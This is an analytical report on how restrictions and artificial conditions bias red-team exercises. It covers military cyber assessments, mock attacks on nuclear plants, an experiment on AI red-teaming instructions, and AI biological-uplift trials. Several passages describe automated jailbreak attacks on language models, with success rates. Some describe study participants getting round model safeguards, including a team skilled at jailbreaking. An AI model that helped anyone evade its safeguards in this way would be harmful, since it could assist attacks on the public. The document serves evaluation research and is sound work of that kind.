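A red team's failure is harder to interpret. Route Fifty's *DOD systems tougher to crack, but still at risk* (2019) reports that in the 50 assessments for fiscal 2018, red teams more often struggled to get into networks or keep their access. DOT&E thought the defences had improved. But its *Cyber Assessments*, on fiscal 2019, described a widening gap between what red teams and hostile states could do. If the red teams were falling behind real attackers, some of their failures would be weak evidence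 of how the networks would fare in a war.

DOT&E's results for different kinds of attacker support this worry. In one annual report, DOT&E wrote that some programmes and networks had, for the first time, defended themselves effectively against red teams imitating attackers with limited skills. Yet in major exercises, the commands' most important missions remained at risk when red teams imitated an advanced state. The networks may have differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But anyone who saw only the tests against weak attackers would have been much too optimistic about how well the missions were protected.

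Red teams often had too few people to carry out stronger attacks, even when no rule forbade them. Breaking Defense (2022) quoted DOT&E's finding that its red teams were "stretched thin" and couldn't routinely imitate sophisticated attacks by a near-equal power. DOT&E reported a similar shortage for fiscal 2022. Cyber assessments are inexpensive by military standards. DOT&E put the cost of one, including the red team, at $400,000 to $800,000, while a large exercise cost $8 million to $18 million.

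DOT&E also found that commands that regularly trained under cyberattack were better at keeping their critical missions going. This is a good argument for realistic exercises, though well-run commands may also be more willing to allow red-team attacks.

By fiscal 2023 several commands were making their exercises more realistic, with Indo-Pacific Command in the lead. DOT&E said the added realism let it imitate more advanced attackers in selected events. It also reported that even relatively simple cyberattacks using radio signals had caused critical disruptions to missions.

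The programme was still running in fiscal 2025, when DOT&E described its work with US Cyber Command. But in May 2025 the defense secretary ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. According to GAO (2026), the office was still analysing its workforce and workload in June 2026. It isn't clear that DOT&E will have the additional red teamers that more realistic exercises need.

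### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, began testing their guards with mock attacks in 1991. It suspended the tests after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) reviewed the reports on 80 of the tests.

Plants had up to 12 months' notice of a test. They needed some warning, because a second team of guards had to protect the plant from real attackers while the first team dealt with the mock ones. But many plants also used the time to add guards, fences and defensive positions, or to give their guards extra training. Afterwards they could return to their usual security, because the NRC could only hold a plant to its written security plan.

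These additions are an artificiality, not a restriction. The attackers could still try the same things, but were less likely to succeed. GAO compared the plants that had prepared in this way with those that hadn't:

| Defences during the test | Plants | Plants that lost at least one mock attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beyond the security plan | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

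A gap this large is unlikely to be luck. But nobody assigned plants to the two groups at random, and the plants that prepared may already have been better run. If so, the preparations helped less than the table suggests.

Poor records could have the opposite effect. The test reports mention extra guards in only 11 cases, but an NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 tests had used them, and that these plants had on average 80 per cent more guards than their plans called for. If the official was right, the number of plants that could have used only their normal guard force was at most:

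80 − 52 = 28

The table includes 35 such plants, so at least seven of them must have had extra guards. If the extra guards helped, plants with only ordinary defences probably lost more than 54 per cent of the time.

The attackers were also weak. Plants used off-duty guards, guards from other companies' plants, and managers. The guards had been trained to defend a plant but not to attack one, and the managers had little or no training in either. GAO pointed out that some of these attackers might also want the defenders to win, because that would make the plant's security look adequate.

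Most participants carried rubber guns, so controllers had to decide who had been shot. In one test, the controllers couldn't tell when a weapon had been "fired" or whether anyone had been hit. The Energy Department, which runs mock attacks on its own nuclear sites, usually used laser equipment that registers hits automatically. It also had a trained attack force drawn from guards at all its sites.

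The NRC restricted the attackers' capabilities too. Its "design basis threat", in effect a threat profile with legal force, describes the attack that a plant must be able to defeat, including the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. But none of the tests used every capability in it. The official in charge of the programme told GAO that the full version would have been so rigorous that the attackers would have won too often, and the programme might have been abolished as a result.

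That fear may have been realistic, since no law or regulation required the tests and the plants' owners took part voluntarily. A weak test that finds some problems is better than none. But the NRC withheld these capabilities partly because of the results they would have produced, so a plant that passed hadn't shown it could defeat the attack it was legally required to defeat.

The NRC called GAO's review unbalanced and "of a historical nature" because it concentrated on the years before September 2001. GAO replied that there was nothing more recent to assess, because the NRC had suspended the old programme and had not yet settled on a new one. The NRC's objection doesn't affect what the old tests show about restrictions.

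### What the NRC reformed

In November 2000 the NRC stopped letting plants add guards, barriers or defensive positions for a test. It ran only eight tests under this rule before suspending the programme, too few to tell how much difference the rule made.

A redesigned programme was fully in place by late 2004. The NRC says it now tests each plant every three years instead of about every eight, with more realism and a tougher design basis threat. It still gives plants advance notice, for safety and logistics. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, so the tests no longer depend on the industry's willingness to take part.

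The new design basis threat still limits how strong the attackers can be. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes how the NRC revised it in April 2003 to include more attackers, more types of weapon and a larger vehicle bomb. The revised threat is still smaller than the largest attack terrorists could mount. For example, the NRC assumed that several terrorist cells like those of September 2001 wouldn't all attack the same plant. Its regulations also excuse plants from defending themselves against an "enemy of the United States". Officials said this provision, which dates from 1967, was meant to cover a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

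Some limit is reasonable, since an electricity company can't be expected to fight off an army, but the way the NRC chose it was a problem. Its threat specialists circulated a draft, and the industry objected that certain weapons would be too expensive to defend against or were the government's responsibility. The specialists then dropped some of those weapons. NRC officials told GAO that they had done so after further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because of the objections. GAO didn't claim that this was false, but thought the process made it look as if the industry had influenced the assessment of the terrorist threat.

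The NRC's commissioners also rejected two weapons that the specialists thought terrorists could plausibly use against a plant. The commissioners judged that a private guard force couldn't reasonably be expected to defend against these weapons, but they had no written criteria for what was reasonable. The NRC has since changed its process to further separate its threat analysis from its discussions with the industry.

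By November 2005 the NRC had tested 20 of the 65 sites under the new programme and said the sites had generally done well. GAO staff watched three of the tests, and in one the attack plan had leaked, which may have helped the guards. Limiting the number of extra guards cannot remove the advantage of knowing the attackers' plan.

### An experiment with the instructions

Organisers of live exercises rarely change one thing at a time. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker the same and changed its instructions.

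They began by reviewing 228 AI red-teaming efforts, 38 by people and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways. Four concern the wording: how specifically the instructions name the harm to look for, how long they are, whether they give examples, and whether they define harm. The others are the attackers' expertise, the system under attack, the rules on what attackers may do, the division of work, the method of judging results, the required format, the limits on time and attempts, whether everyone works at once, and the incentives.

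One exercise simply asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into categories. Some gave people 30 minutes and others two weeks. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the same kind of harm with almost entirely different instructions.

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took the instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the AI security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each of them for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, which included misuse of their creative work. It did this at three levels of detail. The broadest version named only the kind of harm, the middle one named a narrower category, and the most specific one added a particular example. This gave:

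5 exercises × 3 kinds of harm × 3 levels of detail = 45 sets of instructions

The same AI model then produced 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five target models:

45 × 100 × 5 = 22,500 attacks

Some responses were unusable, which left 20,812 to analyse. Another AI model scored each response from 1 to 10 for harmful compliance, and the researchers counted a 6 or above as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded | Set by the researchers? |
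|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, specific 17.3% | Yes |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% | No |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% | No |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% | No |

The averages for specificity combine different patterns across types of harm. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent for harm to autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent, then rose to 22.7 per cent.

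A more specific instruction can also give the attacker a harder target. AI developers try especially hard to stop their models from helping with severe physical harm. On GLM-5.2, one of the better-guarded targets, success at causing physical harm fell from 13.9 per cent with broad instructions to 5.3 per cent with the most specific ones. The specific instructions may just have directed the attacker towards better-guarded harms, without making it any less capable. For harm to autonomy, Feffer and colleagues think that narrow instructions reduced the range of attacks the attacking model tried, which is closer to what a restriction does to a red team.

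We should be more cautious about examples and definitions, which came with the original five sets of instructions. Only Anthropic's and the AI Security Institute's instructions gave examples, so we are comparing two exercises with the other three, and anything else those two had in common could explain the gap. The comparison for definitions has the same problem, because only Meta's and the institute's instructions defined harm. Length also varied with the original instructions, though the rewriting changed it too.

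Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more advanced commercial model as the attacker. Its attacks succeeded more often, and specificity and length again made a clear difference. But the effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for other differences between the five exercises. They were significant without this adjustment, though that offers little reassurance because those differences are the reason to doubt the effects.

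Against the commercial model, specificity, examples and definitions still mattered, but length had no clear effect (p = 0.33, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large).

The researchers conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. In their main analysis, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change in the target by 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17 per cent, the first change alone would raise the rate to about 20 per cent, and the second alone to about 21 per cent.

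This holds only for the five original targets, all models that anyone can download. When the researchers added the commercial model as a sixth target, the spread between targets grew so much that a typical change of target multiplied the odds by about 5.7. Instructions still affect the results, but having a well-defended model as the target affects them far more.

The attackers were also AI models, and people might respond differently to the same instructions. An experienced tester may ignore a bad example or ask the organisers what they want. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations can't replace studies with human participants. The study also relied on a single AI judge and counted both mild and severe harms as successes.

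Finally, these studies measured how often attacks succeeded rather than uplift, and they had no comparison group. An instruction that makes attacks on a model more successful won't necessarily make that model look more useful to a criminal.

### What we can say about cause

The nuclear tests used real guards at real plants, and we can believe without an experiment that 80 per cent more guards make a plant harder to attack. But we can't tell how much of the gap between 22 and 54 per cent came from the preparations. The NRC could have found out by testing each plant twice, once with its normal defences and once with the stronger ones, in random order.

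We know even less about the effect of the capabilities that the NRC withheld. The official in charge, who knew the programme well, expected them to produce too many defeats, but the NRC never tested this. The red teams, networks and exercises in the military reports all changed from year to year, so a drop in successful attacks could have several causes.

Feffer and colleagues can be more confident about the effect of specificity because they changed only the attacker's instructions. Their experiment shows that wording alone can change an attacker's results. They didn't test rules such as a ban on night attacks or a five-day limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much such rules would hold back a human team.

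So Millennium Challenge was probably not a one-off. Organisers of very different tests also gave attackers too little time or withheld their best weapons, sometimes because they feared the attackers would win. But we can't use this evidence to calculate how far to correct the result of a restricted test. If a plant's defenders beat attackers who lack some of the weapons in the design basis threat, we can't calculate their chances against attackers who have them all.

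## Do restrictions make AI uplift look smaller or larger than it is?

Restrictions can make AI uplift look either smaller or larger than it is. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withheld weapons from its mock attackers, this could only make the plants look safer, because each test measured how often one team of attackers won. An uplift exercise instead measures the gap between two groups of attackers, so a restriction makes uplift look too small if it mainly hinders the people with AI, and too large if it mainly hinders the comparison group. Applying the same rule to both groups doesn't solve the problem, because the rule may hinder one group much more than the other.

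### What random assignment protects

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and forbid everyone from asking an expert for help. If the people with AI do much better, AI is probably the reason, but the result applies only to people who can't ask an expert. If real attackers can ask one, those without AI might do better than the comparison group did, and the true gap could be much smaller.

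*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes internal validity, which is whether the AI caused the difference between the groups, from external validity, which is whether the finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. Random assignment supports internal validity only. A sound experiment with a badly chosen measure gives, in the paper's words, "a credible answer to the wrong question". A restricted exercise can do the same if its readers want to know about unrestricted attackers.

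Even internal validity can suffer if people leave partway through. The same researchers describe a study in which the comparison participants who struggle most drop out. They say this inflates the apparent effect of the AI, but it would more likely shrink it. If the analysts count only the people who finish, losing the weakest members raises the comparison group's average score and narrows the gap with the AI group.

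### Closing off a route

For attackers who are free to choose how they attack:

uplift = best success rate available with AI − best success rate available without AI

This is a difference in percentage points, so 20 points means 20 more successes for every 100 attackers. Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio instead. The definition uses the best rate because a real attacker can pick the route most likely to work, and AI may change which route that is.

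In an invented example based on the port game, participants can try to close the harbour by laying mines from fishing boats or by hacking its computers. Mining succeeds 30 per cent of the time without AI and 35 per cent with it. Hacking succeeds 10 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent with it. Participants therefore choose mining when they don't have AI and hacking when they do.

| Routes allowed | Best rate without AI | Best rate with AI | Measured uplift |
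|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% (boats) | 50% (computers) | 20 points |
| Boats only | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Computers only | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

The organisers might ban the computer attack because they have no safe copy of the harbour's network. This costs the AI group 15 points and costs the comparison group nothing, because nobody in it was going to attack the computers anyway. But if the organisers study only computer attacks, the comparison group loses its boats, and 20 points with them, while the AI group loses nothing. In general:

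measured uplift = true uplift + points the comparison group loses − points the AI group loses

If the true uplift is 20, the ban on computers lowers the measured uplift to 5, because the AI group loses 15 and the group without AI loses nothing. The ban on boats raises it to 40, because the group without AI loses 20 and the AI group loses nothing. The measured uplift is right only if both groups lose the same amount.

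Safety researchers have good reasons to study the route where they expect AI to help most, but they will tend to overstate the overall uplift if they exclude the route attackers would take without AI. The 40-point result correctly describes how much AI helps with attacks on the harbour's computers, but it doesn't mean that giving AI to 100 attackers would close the port 40 more times.

The AI group's success rate is easier to interpret than the gap between the groups. Taking away routes can't raise the best rate available, so unrestricted attackers with AI could do at least as well as the restricted group did, provided the organisers gave that group no unrealistic help. The gap, however, could be smaller without the restrictions.

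### When attackers don't take the best route

These figures assume that attackers know which route is best and take it. Uplift can't be negative under that assumption, because attackers with AI can always ignore it. Real participants may stick to what they know or follow bad advice from the AI, so a group with AI can do worse than a group without it.

A restriction can help attackers who choose badly. Suppose half of the AI group uses the boats out of habit. The group's success rate is then the average of 35 and 50 per cent, or 42.5 per cent, and uplift falls from 20 points to 12.5. Banning the boats would force everyone onto the better route and raise the success rate to 50 per cent.

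AI can also help people choose a route. If people in the comparison group can't tell which route is better and split evenly between them, they succeed 20 per cent of the time. If the AI recommends the computers and everyone in the AI group follows that advice, the group still succeeds 50 per cent of the time, so uplift is 30 points. An exercise that prescribes the route can't measure this help.

People's choices also change as they learn to use AI. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to these tools probably wouldn't show much uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about them. A study of newcomers could therefore underestimate the uplift for practised attackers, even if its results were accurate for newcomers.

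The definition also counts every success equally. If the computers would stay down for a month but a team could clear the mines in a day, the success rates alone wouldn't show that the organisers had banned the more damaging attack.

### Skipping a step

Organisers sometimes skip a step that would be illegal or dangerous to carry out, and let all participants continue as if they had completed it. This removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face, but it can either raise or lower the measured uplift.

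In a second invented example, participants must get through three steps. Without AI they have a 50 per cent chance at each. With AI their chances are 60, 50 and 80 per cent. If passing one step doesn't affect the chances at the next, we can multiply them:

without AI: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

with AI: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24%

| Steps in the exercise | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
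| All three | 12.5% | 24% | 11.5 points | 1.92 |
| Skip step one | 25% | 40% | 15 points | 1.6 |
| Skip step two | 25% | 48% | 23 points | 1.92 |
| Skip step three | 25% | 30% | 5 points | 1.2 |

The ratio for the whole task is the product of the ratios for each step, 1.2 × 1 × 1.6 = 1.92. Skipping a step removes its ratio from that product. AI doesn't help at step two, so skipping it leaves the overall ratio at 1.92. But skipping it also doubles both groups' success rates, which doubles the difference between them.

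Skipping step one makes the ratio smaller and the difference larger, so an organiser could make this change appear to understate or overstate AI uplift by choosing which figure to report.

Testing each step separately would give differences of 10, 0 and 30 points. A report that AI adds 30 points at step three would be true, but 30 points is more than twice the uplift for the whole task.

The steps may not be independent, because people who would have failed step two are probably less skilled than those who would have passed it. If the organisers let them continue anyway, those participants may do worse at step three than the multiplication predicts.

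### Mistakes in scoring

Organisers can leave every route and step in place and still get the wrong answer if their scorers make mistakes. In a third invented example, people truly succeed 10 per cent of the time without AI and 30 per cent with it. The scorers recognise 80 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the failures. With 100 people in each group:

| | Real successes counted | Failures wrongly passed | Total counted |
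|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 17 |
| With AI | 24 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 31 |

The measured gap is 14 points, although the true gap is 20. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, give the general formula:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

A false positive is a failure that the scorers pass, and a false negative is a success that they miss. If 10% of failures are passed and 20% of successes are missed, a true uplift of 20 percentage points shrinks to a measured uplift of 20 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.2) = 14 points. The ratio of the two groups' success rates also shrinks, from 3 to about 1.8. According to *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, this is the usual result in medical trials when scoring error rates are the same in both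 groups.

The formula assumes that scorers make mistakes at the same rates in both groups, which Kahan and colleagues expect when scorers don't know who received the treatment. Such mistakes can hide uplift but can't, on average, create it, because they reduce the true difference between the groups to a fraction of its size, and a difference of zero stays zero.

Scorers who favour one group can make AI appear to provide uplift when it provides none. The next table keeps the comparison group's score at 17 per cent and changes only how the scorers treat the people with AI.

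| Scoring of the AI group | Counted as successful | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the comparison group | 31% | 14 points |
| Scorers mistake fluent writing for skill and pass 30% of failures | 45% | 28 points |
| Scorers distrust AI's help and recognise only 50% of successes | 22% | 5 points |

If the AI made no difference and both groups truly succeeded 10 per cent of the time, the scorers impressed by fluent writing would still report success rates of 35 per cent with AI and 17 per cent without it, an uplift of 18 points.

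Evidence from medicine suggests that this is a real risk when scoring requires judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of earlier comparisons, found that scorers who knew, or may have known, the groups exaggerated the treatment's benefit on subjective yes-or-no outcomes. The odds ratio in those trials was on average 0.64 times the figure in trials with blinded scorers, though this estimate came from a single earlier study and its margin of error ran from 0.43 to 0.96. When the review combined objective and subjective outcomes, it found almost no effect from scorers knowing the groups.

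In some trials, scorers who knew the groups and scorers who didn't have rated the same patients, which is a fairer test. *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled three studies of such trials, and the results also suggest that scorers who know the groups probably exaggerate benefits.

We can't assume that scorers' bias runs in the same direction in uplift exercises as in medical trials. Doctors who score a trial may hope that the treatment works, but an AI company's scorers may hope that its model looks harmless. Scorers may also recognise AI-written work even if nobody tells them which group produced it.

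An expert check can increase bias if it covers only the attempts that passed the first time. Suppose the experts in the third example have the same error rates as the original scorers and make their mistakes independently. Checking the passes reduces false positives from 10 per cent to 1 per cent but raises the share of successes missed from 20 to 36 per cent, so the measured gap falls from 14 points to 12.6. Kahan and colleagues found that checking only suspected successes typically increases bias, and they advise against it in most cases.

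It does move the ratio here to about 2.7, which is closer to the true value, because false positives had greatly inflated the comparison group's low score. A majority vote of three independent scorers on every attempt would give a more accurate estimate of the difference, at 17.4 points. If the three always make the same mistakes, though, the extra scorers add nothing.

Scoring errors also make real uplift harder to detect. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* includes calculations for a medical trial with 2,512 patients. With perfect scoring, the trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 points. If scorers recognised only 80 per cent of successes and 80 per cent of failures, the difference had to be nearly twice as large, though still under 10 points, to have the same chance of being detected. Most uplift exercises have far fewer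 participants, so this loss of sensitivity is a bigger problem for them.

### Too little time

A time limit can make uplift look smaller or larger, depending on how short it is. These invented figures describe a task that takes most people weeks:

| Time allowed | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0% | 1% | 1 point |
| One week | 5% | 30% | 25 points |
| Three months | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

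When participants have one day, almost everyone fails, with or without AI. Researchers call this a floor effect, because the scores can't go any lower and researchers can't tell from them which group is further from success. When participants have a week, those with AI have a large lead because it saves them time. When they have three months, many people without AI catch up.

If the threat profile describes an attacker with three months, the one-day exercise greatly understates uplift and the one-week exercise overstates it. If the attacker has only a week, the correct uplift is 25 points.

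A task can also be too easy. If 98 per cent of people succeed without AI, the measured uplift can be at most two percentage points. This ceiling effect is most likely when experts attempt simple tasks.

Limits on the number of attempts have a similar effect. If one attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time without AI and 30 per cent with it, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 41 per cent without AI and 83 per cent with it. The gap grows from 20 points to 42. After 20 attempts, the chances are 88 per cent and almost 100 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 12 points.

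### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose all 15 teams with AI fail. That doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. If each team has a chance p of success, the chance that all 15 fail is (1 − p)¹⁵. We can find the value of p at which this would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

At 95 per cent confidence, the result rules out a true success rate above about 18 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent is still consistent with the result, because at that rate all the teams would fail in about one exercise in five.

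The rule of three, a well-known shortcut, divides three by the number of attempts. It would give 20 per cent here, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples larger than 30. An exact formula also lets researchers choose another confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* stresses this advantage for small studies. At 99 per cent confidence, 15 failures rule out only rates above about 26 per cent.

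The comparison group's success rate can't be below zero, so uplift in this exercise can't be more than about 18 percentage points either, at the same 95 per cent confidence. This holds even if all the comparison teams failed too, although the ratio of the two success rates would then be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

If the 15 teams are the whole exercise and only five of them have AI, then even if all five fail, the result rules out only success rates above about 45 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues list a real exercise this small, with 15 teams and four to six in each condition. Ruling out a success rate above 1 per cent would take 299 teams with AI and no successes.

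Even the 18 per cent limit applies only to teams like these under the same conditions. If the teams had one day, we can't use it to infer how often they would succeed in three months. The limit also holds only if the scorers catch every success. If they miss a fifth, it rises to about 23 per cent.

Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating a lack of statistical significance as evidence of safety. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers state beforehand how much uplift would be too small to matter and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If none of 15 teams succeeded, researchers could pass this test only if they had counted an uplift of 18 percentage points as too small to matter.

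### Rules that affect only one group

If the organisers remove search engines or textbooks that attackers could easily get, the comparison group does worse and uplift looks larger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, acknowledges that it isn't always obvious which tools are realistic. According to Paskov and colleagues, some studies allow only basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others let participants consult human experts. If the attacker has no expert to ask, giving one to the comparison group makes uplift look too small.

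Participants in the comparison group may also use AI secretly. The standard notes that they can use commercial AI tools after hours, and that performance bonuses may tempt them to. If AI raises the success rate from 10 per cent to 30 per cent and a quarter of the comparison group uses it, that group's rate rises to 15 per cent and the measured uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 15. This assumes that the AI they use is as good as the one under test.

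By contrast, a model's safeguards may block requests from the AI group. The measured uplift may then be accurate for attackers who face the same refusals, but it is too low for attackers who can get around them. The safeguards can also change without the researchers' knowledge. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that the same model was refusing many more requests than when the team started designing its experiment.

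*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that participants who know they have been denied AI may lose heart, which makes uplift look larger. Or they may work harder to prove that they don't need it, which makes uplift look smaller.

### The likely direction of each bias

In this table, uplift means the difference in percentage points unless it mentions the ratio. Each direction assumes that nothing else changes.

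| Restriction or artificiality | Mechanism | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the route where AI helps most | The AI group loses its best option | Smaller |
| Ban the best route without AI | The comparison group loses its best option | Larger |
| Prescribe one route | AI can't help people choose, and one group may lose its best route | Either |
| Skip a step where AI doesn't help | More people in both groups get through | Larger difference, same ratio |
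| Skip a step where AI helps | The exercise leaves out some of AI's help | Smaller ratio, difference either way |
| Set a very short time limit | Almost everyone fails | Smaller |
| Set a moderately short time limit | People without AI run out of time first | Larger |
| Set a very easy task | Almost everyone succeeds | Smaller |
| Take ordinary tools from the comparison group | People without AI do worse than real attackers would | Larger |
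| Fail to stop secret AI use | Some of the comparison group gets AI's help | Smaller |
| Leave on safeguards that attackers can get round | The AI group gets less help than attackers would | Smaller |
| Score both groups equally badly | Mistakes blur the difference between them | Smaller |
| Score the AI group too generously | Scorers count false successes with AI | Larger |
| Score the AI group too harshly | Scorers miss real successes with AI | Smaller |

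## What restrictions have AI uplift exercises placed on their attackers?

Researchers running biological uplift exercises have limited how long their attackers could work, whom they could ask for help and how much of the job they had to do themselves. Two of the resulting biases are fairly clear. When safeguards blocked an AI model's answers, AI looked less useful than it would be to someone who could get round them. When almost nobody could finish the task, a real difference between people with and without AI was hard to detect. The direction of most other biases is uncertain, because the organisers applied the same rules to both groups and didn't repeat the exercise without those rules.

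The early exercises took place on paper. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which people answered written questions about making a biological weapon. Later exercises took place in laboratories and used harmless materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in Massachusetts.

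| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 15 teams of three researchers | 50 biology experts and 50 students, each alone | 10 laboratory employees new to this work, each alone | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, each alone |
| Task | Write an attack plan | Answer five questions | Complete one three-day procedure | Complete five laboratory tasks |
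| Time | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | One session of up to five hours | Two attempts | Eight weeks, 156 hours |
| AI safeguards | On | Off for experts, on for students | Not reported | Safety classifiers off |
| Off limits | Dark web, print, sources not in English | The AI's own tools, such as web browsing | Other participants | Messaging, email, posting on forums, study at home |
| Scoring | Eight experts, after discussion | Experts who didn't know the groups | Laboratory tests | Laboratory tests by staff who didn't know the groups |

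### Plans and written answers

Mouton and colleagues let each team choose any plan that fitted its scenario. This is close to free play, although nobody had to carry the plan out. The researchers wrote four scenarios, each with its own attacker, aims and resources, and assigned three teams to each. One team had only the internet, and the other two also had an AI model, either LLM A or LLM B.

Four experts scored the biology of each plan from 1 to 9, and four others scored its security and operations. The researchers then combined the two average scores:

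viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scored 9 for one and 1 for the other would get 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5, because an attack needs both parts to work. The experts scored each plan provisionally, heard from whoever had given it the lowest and highest scores, and then scored it again. In their account of the scoring, the researchers don't say whether the experts knew which teams had used AI.

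The eight main teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the four without it averaged 3.52, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Based on the individual scores, the 95 per cent range for AI's effect runs from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the exercise couldn't rule out modest help. The experts rated none of the plans satisfactory because all of them had serious flaws.

Safeguards probably made LLM A look less useful than it was. It refused many detailed questions, and most teams using it said they went back to ordinary searching. LLM B answered more readily, but teams using it lost time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers.

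Mouton and colleagues saw the main teams struggling and added a team skilled at jailbreaking (persuading a model to ignore its safeguards). That team scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. But the researchers concluded that jailbreaking hadn't helped and that the team did well because it read the scientific literature carefully. This doesn't show that LLM A's refusals didn't hold back the teams using it, because the jailbreaking team used LLM B.

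The scoring may also partly explain why the jailbreaking team came first. The team finished late, so only four experts assessed its plan, and they skipped the group discussion. That discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A half-point drop would have put the jailbreaking team behind the best main team, which scored 5.11.

The bans on the dark web, print and foreign-language sources were meant to keep the teams consistent. They may have made uplift look larger by hindering the teams without AI more, since those teams could not consult a model instead. The effect was probably small, because one team achieved a lot with academic papers that anyone could find.

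Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their participants might not have known enough to imitate real attackers, or that the study's design might have stopped anyone from producing a good plan. Either could have hidden real uplift. They also thought that differences between teams mattered more than access to AI. One team without AI spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario. It was the only team without AI in that scenario, so its low score may have made AI look more helpful there.

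OpenAI's trial was much closer to a script. Each participant answered five set questions, one for each stage from the initial idea to the release of a weapon. The questions concerned different organisms, so that nobody would learn a complete method. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody had to make the stages fit together, so the trial couldn't measure how much AI might help with that.

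Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy.

The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get round its safeguards. The trial can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of safeguards, so it doesn't establish that AI helps experts more than students. The safeguards probably lowered the students' uplift, but it is unclear by how much, since only about 10 per cent of their conversations contained a refusal.

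For security reasons, OpenAI also turned off GPT-4's tools, including web browsing and data analysis. This very likely made the measured uplift smaller than it would be with the full product, because only the AI group lost help.

The five-hour limit, which OpenAI lists as a limitation, seems to have constrained few participants. Only two of the 100 ran out of time, and the typical participant finished in about three hours. The questions were a tighter constraint, because each took 20 to 30 minutes and a real attacker would spend far longer on any of these stages.

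The human graders didn't know who had used AI, but the answers written with AI tended to be longer. OpenAI couldn't tell whether those answers were more complete or whether people working from web pages wrote less down, so the measured gains in completeness may be too large. The accuracy scores could understate the gains, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. An early failure can also end a real attempt, but this scoring hides any help the AI gave with later steps.

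RAND found no apparent uplift, and OpenAI found mild uplift. Walsh (2024) argued, fairly, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that readers shouldn't treat either result as conclusive, given the limits of the studies' designs.

### A pilot with ten people

A written plan doesn't show whether its author could carry it out. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore asked volunteers with no laboratory experience to perform a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had only the internet, and five others had both the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model designed to reason through problems.

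The organisers made the work easier by supplying all the materials, after a technician had checked that the procedure worked with them, and by having an expert help anyone who got stuck. Sometimes the expert helped a volunteer write a better question for the AI.

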